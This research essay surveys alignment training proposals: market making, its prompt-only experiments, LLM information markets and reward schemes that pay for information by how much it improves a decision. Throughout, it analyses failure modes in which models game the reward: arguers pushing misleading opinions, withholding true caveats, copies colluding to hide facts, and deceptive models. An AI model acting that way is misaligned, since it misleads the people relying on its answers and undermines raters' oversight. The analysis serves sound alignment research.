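Some misleading arguments have an effective reply. Shah imagined an arguer who claims that two of 100 numbers, picked at random, were 20 and 30, so the total must be about 2,500. In fact the two numbers were among the largest, and the total is about 1,000. The arguer can earn a further reward by revealing this, so the mistake should not last. But the reply has to come within the allowed number of rounds, and the person has to read it. Another commenter, Ofer, worried about an opening argument that persuades the person to ignore everything after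 it. The forecast would then settle at once on whatever the first argument recommended. Requiring the person to read the whole transcript would not solve this if they had already decided to dismiss the rest.

Opinions may also take too long to settle. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about it ever since, partly with ideas that nobody had in 1690. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns where opinion stands at that moment, which may depend mostly on the person's background. Hubinger intended training to continue until opinions settled, but a developer who discarded questions that took too long would train the predictor only on easier ones. Nobody could then be sure how it would handle a question like the one from 1690. Hubinger guessed that a non-deceptive model would probably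 pursue some odd substitute for the settled opinion.

On questions of value, a settled opinion may be the best available target, but people who have read the same arguments can settle in different places. A predictor trained on one person's conclusions learns that person's values, and one trained on many people's gives the spread of their answers. The developer still has to decide whose conclusions count, as with the Habermas Machine or a public constitution. The predictor could at least show which disagreements are likely to remain after a full exchange of arguments and which come from things people have not yet heard.

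### Experiments with prompts instead of training

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents the first implementation, a toy notebook in which open language models play the two roles. It shows that models can follow the procedure, but Holmes had not yet written the training steps and did not evaluate how well the method works.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the loop on five sets of questions with known answers, also without training any models. The same model played both roles. The predictor estimated the probability that a claim was true, rather than a person's final opinion, and gave its reasons. The arguer then wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible. The loop ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

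The team measured how much more accurate the model's last forecast was than its first on several sets of questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge. Scruples contains moral dilemmas from online forums, and two parts of the ETHICS collection test basic moral intuitions and ideas of justice. In one example, the model had to judge whether it was wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid. The table shows the average change in accuracy for each family of models, in percentage points.

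| Family | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Scruples | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, five models | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3, seven models | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3, four models | +5.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The GPT average for justice appears to be a mistake, since the five individual results average −0.3. The Llama average for TruthfulQA depends almost entirely on the 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained one point on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Only two of these involved a Qwen model, the smallest one in both cases. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

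Gho and colleagues report that middle-sized models benefited most. They suggest that very small models cannot make good use of the arguments and that large ones have less room to improve because they start out more accurate, but this explanation is a guess. Among the Qwen models, the average gain across the five sets rises from almost nothing at 0.6 billion parameters to 14 points at 8 billion, falls to 4 points at 32 billion, then rises again to 6.5 points at 235 billion. The smallest model gained most in the GPT-4.1 series and the largest did in the Llama family, so the peak at middle sizes is clear only in the Qwen family.

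The stopping rule is too loose to show that an opinion has settled. Forecasts of 42%, 52% and 60% would end the loop, even though the answer has changed from no to yes and the probability is still rising. The team does not report how often this happened or how many questions reached the limit of ten forecasts. A stricter rule might have changed the final accuracy.

The gains are hard to interpret because the baseline was a single answer, whereas by the end the model had answered the question up to ten times and read up to nine arguments. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the arguments. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a baseline that gives the model the same number of attempts without an arguer, or one that takes a majority vote over ten separate answers.

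The experiment also did not test dishonest arguments. The team instructed the arguer not to make anything up, and acknowledges assuming good faith. In training, the arguer would be rewarded for whatever moved the forecast, so it could learn to ignore such an instruction. The experiment also did not use arguers more capable than the predictor, which is the situation methods like debate are meant for.

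Gho and colleagues also state that market making was up to eight percentage points more accurate than debate, but they give no results for debate and do not describe how they ran it.

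## Paying for information that improves a decision

Market making rewards an argument for moving a person's opinion, whether or not the person then acts differently. If Maria, the insurance worker, already plans to retrain as a nurse, another argument for nursing might raise her confidence from 70% to 90% without changing her plan. Learning that two local hospitals pay their trainees would change where she applies. Some researchers therefore propose paying for information according to how much it improves a decision. The payment can come from a buyer in a market or serve as the reward in training. In both cases, a piece of information is worth

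U(choice made with it) − U(choice made without it) − price

where U measures how good a choice is for the person making it. If Maria would otherwise have taken an unpaid course worth $20,000 to her, and a paid place is worth $50,000, the information is worth $30,000 minus its price. If she would have found the hospitals anyway, it is worth nothing.

### Why information is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. If they pay before seeing it, they may get something useless. Economists call this problem the buyer's inspection paradox.

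Arrow suggested that buyers might go by the average value of similar information in the past. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that a price based on the average is too low for sellers with unusually valuable information. These sellers leave the market, the average falls, and buyers offer even less. Patents and confidentiality agreements offer some protection, but it is hard to prove that someone has used an idea they were shown. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups which found that many never reached a deal with an investor, possibly because the founders feared imitation.

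### The Information Bazaar

People cannot choose to forget what they have read. A language model keeps nothing from a conversation unless the software around it saves the text, so it can read a document, decide whether to buy it and then lose all trace of it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market on this principle and called it the Information Bazaar. The conference version is *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024). The market works like this:

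1. A person gives a buyer model a question and a budget.
2. The buyer model posts the question, and seller models reply with passages of text, each with a price.
3. The buyer model reads the passages and decides which ones to buy.
4. The software erases the rejected passages from the buyer model's memory.
5. The buyer model answers the question from what it has bought, or posts follow-up questions and repeats the process.

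The sellers offered passages from 725 research papers about language models. Another model wrote questions, each based on a single passage, and the team selected the best 110. Each question therefore had one "gold" passage known to answer it.

In one experiment, buyer models chose among the gold passage and two alternatives after seeing either the full text or only the titles of the paper and section. The table shows how seeing the full text changed their purchases, in per cent.

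| Buyer model | Gold passage only | Gold passage and others | Alternatives only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

All three models bought only the gold passage more often when they could read it. The sizes of the increases are uncertain because the changes in each row don't add up to zero, as they should if they are percentage points.

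With Llama 2 as the buyer, inspecting passages also led to better final answers for the same amount of money, particularly at higher spending. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once the buyer had spent about $50 in simulated money. But buyers that could inspect passages also had a program that ranked them by relevance, which may explain part of the advantage. GPT-4 judged the answers by comparing them with a reference answer, which could also come from GPT-4. Two people who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

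The models also made some poor purchases. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. It did better when prompted to act out an argument between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. Llama 2 seemed biased against cheap passages, and the order of the options influenced all three models. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their errors are weak evidence about current models.

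A more lasting limitation is that the sellers could not mislead anyone. They offered genuine excerpts at fixed prices, which the team set according to how often other papers cited the first author. A real seller could write a passage to persuade buyers and leave out whatever weakened it.

### Proving that the buyer has forgotten

The researchers control the buyer's memory in a simulation, but a seller in a real market would need proof that the buyer had not kept a copy of the information. Schlegel and Sun propose running the buyer model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner and lets outsiders verify which program is running.

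Stephenson and colleagues describe a negotiation inside such an environment. The seller's model shows an invention to the buyer's model, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the buyer gets the invention and the seller gets paid. Otherwise, the environment deletes the session. Because models make mistakes, the buyer sets a maximum price in advance and the seller's model can reject a low offer.

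The hardware is not perfectly secure, and Schlegel and Sun list several kinds of successful attack. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If p is the chance of detecting a breach at one provider and C is the penalty for each provider caught, the most valuable secret they can safely hold is worth

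C × k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three providers, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, this is $21 million. The calculation assumes that breaches are detected independently and that the providers can pay the penalty.

Information can leak even when forgetting is perfect. *Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback*, a forum post about using such markets for training, points out that the decision to buy reveals something about the information. A buyer is much more likely to pay for evidence that Bigfoot exists than for evidence that he does not, so anyone who sees the purchase can guess what the evidence shows.

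Leaks matter less in training, where the developer controls who receives which information. The inspection paradox does not arise in RLHF because a human rater reads an answer before scoring it, but the rater cannot tell from reading it what the model left out.

### How a true fact can mislead

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show why inspection is not enough. In their example, a buyer must forecast an event and gets a logarithmic score. Suppose the event is that a new drug works, and the buyer's initial forecast is 10%. A seller knows that a trial found a benefit, which would raise the forecast to 40%, and that the trial was very small, which would then lower it to 20%.

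Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the buyer's gain as ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386 for the first fact alone and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 for both. These figures assume that the event occurs, which the buyer does not yet know. The expected gain from moving a forecast from 10% to q, for a buyer who believes q, is

q × ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/0.9)

This gives 0.311 for the first fact alone and 0.044 for both, so the seller still earns more by withholding the second. The last column of the table shows the expected gain for someone who knows both facts and therefore puts the probability at 20%.

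| What the seller reveals | Buyer's forecast | Gain as the buyer sees it | Gain for someone who knows both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| The trial found a benefit | 40% | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| The trial found a benefit but was very small | 20% | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The buyer who learns only the first fact pays the most and forecasts worse than if they had bought nothing. The fact is true, and reading it carefully does not help. Scoring an AI model's answer as soon as a rater has read it creates the same incentive to leave out the caveat.

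A suspicious buyer might not be misled. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's figures, a positive result from a trial without this weakness would justify a forecast of 50%, for an expected gain of 0.511. A seller with such a trial would therefore mention its size, and silence would suggest that the trial was small. Schlegel and Sun call this unravelling, a standard result in the theory of disclosure. But it works only if the buyer knows that the trial's size matters and that the seller knows it. Raters judging a model with far more knowledge than they have often cannot tell what is missing.

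### Getting advice on what to buy

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection, the model that inspects an offer can return to the market and ask whether the offer is worth buying. A rival seller might then offer the missing fact, that the trial was small. A second model inspects that offer and can ask for advice in turn, up to a fixed number of levels. The last model consulted decides first, and each purchase informs the decisions at the levels above it.

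Another example shows that what happens to the advice afterwards matters. A person can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the best choice, rice is somewhat unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers offer two facts about the meal: legumes are toxic, and rice is unhealthy. Another seller offers a third fact, that boiling removes the toxins, to the model deciding whether to buy the first two.

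If each level ran its own Information Bazaar, the model would use the third fact to choose between the first two and then forget it. The person would not know about boiling, so the model's best choice would be to buy only the warning about legumes, and the person would eat rice. Under recursive inspection, the person keeps everything bought along the way and eats boiled legumes. The simpler method works when all sellers have the same information, because a seller can then include the fact about boiling in the original offer.

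Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare recursive inspection with other procedures in which a decision can use information offered to help with it only if the buyer has paid for that information. They prove that a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer expects to do at least as well with recursive inspection as with any of the others. With hindsight, though, the buyer would always have preferred to buy the useful facts without paying for advice about them.

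They also correct a theorem by Rahaman and colleagues, who assumed that reading a passage can never make it less desirable. That assumption is false, because buyers inspect passages partly to reject bad ones. The corrected argument is that a rational buyer can always ignore what they read and choose as they would have without it, so free information cannot make their choices worse on average.

The optimality proof covers the buyer's decisions and takes the sellers' offers as given, so it does not show that anyone would profit from offering the correction. Inspection also takes computing time, which limits how many levels are practical. The forum post proposes that sellers bid for the buyer's attention, with the highest bidder paying for the inspection. This would keep out worthless offers but also favour sellers who gain a lot from being read over those with a useful but unprofitable correction.

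### Judging each contribution at the end

The market is a poor fit for training because a model has to do substantial work to generate each answer, whereas the sellers already have their information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose a separate reward for training. Several copies of a model with the same knowledge take turns adding information to help a person decide. The process ends when the next copy has no expected gain from adding more. The person then reviews the whole sequence and rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision.

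Let aₙ be the choice the person would have made after the first n contributions, and a₀ the choice with none. The reward for contribution n is

E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁)] − cₙ

where E means the person's expectation given everything they have read by the end, and cₙ is a charge for the information. Without a charge, a model could do well by handing over everything it knows.

In the drug example, suppose the first copy mentions only that the trial found a benefit, and the second adds that the benefit was very small. Ignoring the charges, the first copy gets −0.047 for moving the forecast from 10% to 40%, because the person ends up believing 20%. The second gets 0.092 for moving it to 20%. The first copy would have earned 0.044 if it had mentioned both facts, so the model has a reason to include the caveat from the start.

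This reward generalises market making from opinions to any decision. Hubinger's arguer earns one reward for raising the forecast to 40% and another for moving it back down. Under this reward, as in a market scoring rule, a model that changes a decision and then changes it back earns nothing in total, so it cannot earn more by revealing its facts one at a time.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe the equilibrium. The first copy makes a statement that no later copy can profitably add to, once possible replies to the addition are taken into account, so the later copies add nothing. Because the first copy has all the information the others have, it can include any addition that would earn a reward and keep that reward. Among statements that no later copy can profitably add to, it chooses the one that seems most valuable to its reader. After successful training, a single copy could presumably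 answer alone.

The later copies must still reveal the size of the trial during training. If none did, the person would never learn it and the total reward would be 0.311 instead of 0.044. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that a fixed number of copies might collude to withhold it, but expect the possibility of another copy joining to prevent this. That copy would earn 0.092 by revealing the size. But if it is trained to maximize the total reward of all copies, it has no reason to reveal it, so the developer would have to reward each contribution separately, much as Hubinger's arguer must optimize only for its current step.

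The reward also depends on the person's judgment, at the end, of what they would have chosen at each stage and how good each choice looks in hindsight. If they accept a false claim that no copy refutes, the copy that made it keeps its reward. The theory assumes that people interpret the model's statements correctly, including how likely it is to say something false, so the equilibrium result does not apply when they are too trusting.

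### When the truth costs too much to defend

Even with rational people and no collusion, the reward can discourage a model from telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample, which could arise when a doctor has to choose between an old drug and a new one. The doctor prefers the old drug at first. The model knows that the new drug is better, and it could mention three facts (the medical details are invented):

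- Patients in a trial did better on the new drug. On its own, this would persuade the doctor to switch.
- The patients who received the new drug were younger. This cheap objection would persuade the doctor to switch back.
- A long statistical analysis shows that the new drug is better even when age is taken into account. This would settle the matter correctly, but it costs 100 to present.

Choosing the better drug is worth 1. Ideally, the model would mention the trial and stop, since the doctor would then make the right choice at little cost. But if the first copy does this, the second can earn almost 1 by mentioning the patients' age. The doctor then believes the old drug is better, so the first copy's reward is about −1. A third copy could present the analysis, but it would lose 99 by doing so. The first copy therefore says nothing, and the doctor prescribes the worse drug.

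The second fact creates a misleading impression here, whereas in the earlier example it corrected one. The reward does not distinguish the two cases unless someone pays for the third fact. A developer could lower the charge for long explanations, but the charge partly reflects the time someone must spend reading them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the model's answer can never be worse than the best one by more than the cost of defending the truth. This guarantee would be useful when the stakes are much higher than that cost. If the right drug were worth 1,000, the first copy could present the trial and the analysis together and still earn about 900. The guarantee would mean little in the original example, where it would allow a loss of 100 but the doctor can lose at most 1. It would also mean little for many everyday chatbot questions, which have low stakes but whose answers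 would take a long time to explain properly.

### What exists so far

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server for recursive inspection. Users post questions, and people or bots offer answers with a public part and a hidden part. A language model reads the hidden part and can post questions of its own before deciding whether to buy it. They suggest using the server for product reviews, fact-checks like those in Community Notes, and sharing the reasoning behind forecasts.

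The paper reports no experiment with the server, so it provides no evidence on whether sellers would offer corrections or buyers would make better decisions. An early copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *infonomy-server* page lists payments, automated tests and verified information as unfinished. The team may have added some of these since.

The training reward is at an even earlier stage, and no one has reported a training run. Pallavi Sudhir lists reinforcement learning from recursive information markets as current work.

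In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose a market in which shopping agents buy facts about products for small sums. An agent looking for a used car might pay £0.25 for a summary of its service history, £1.50 for detailed records and £20 towards an independent inspection, stopping as soon as it finds a serious fault. The researchers expect this market to reward good products, but they present no experiments and set aside collusion and sellers who hide unfavourable evidence. They add that no existing benchmark tests how well agents buy information on a limited budget.

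A developer could test the training reward on decisions with known best answers. For each decision, the model would receive a set of claims, including some that are persuasive but easy to correct and some that are true but hard to defend. Comparing this model with one trained on ordinary ratings would show whether the new reward makes a model include more corrections, and how often it makes the model leave out true claims.
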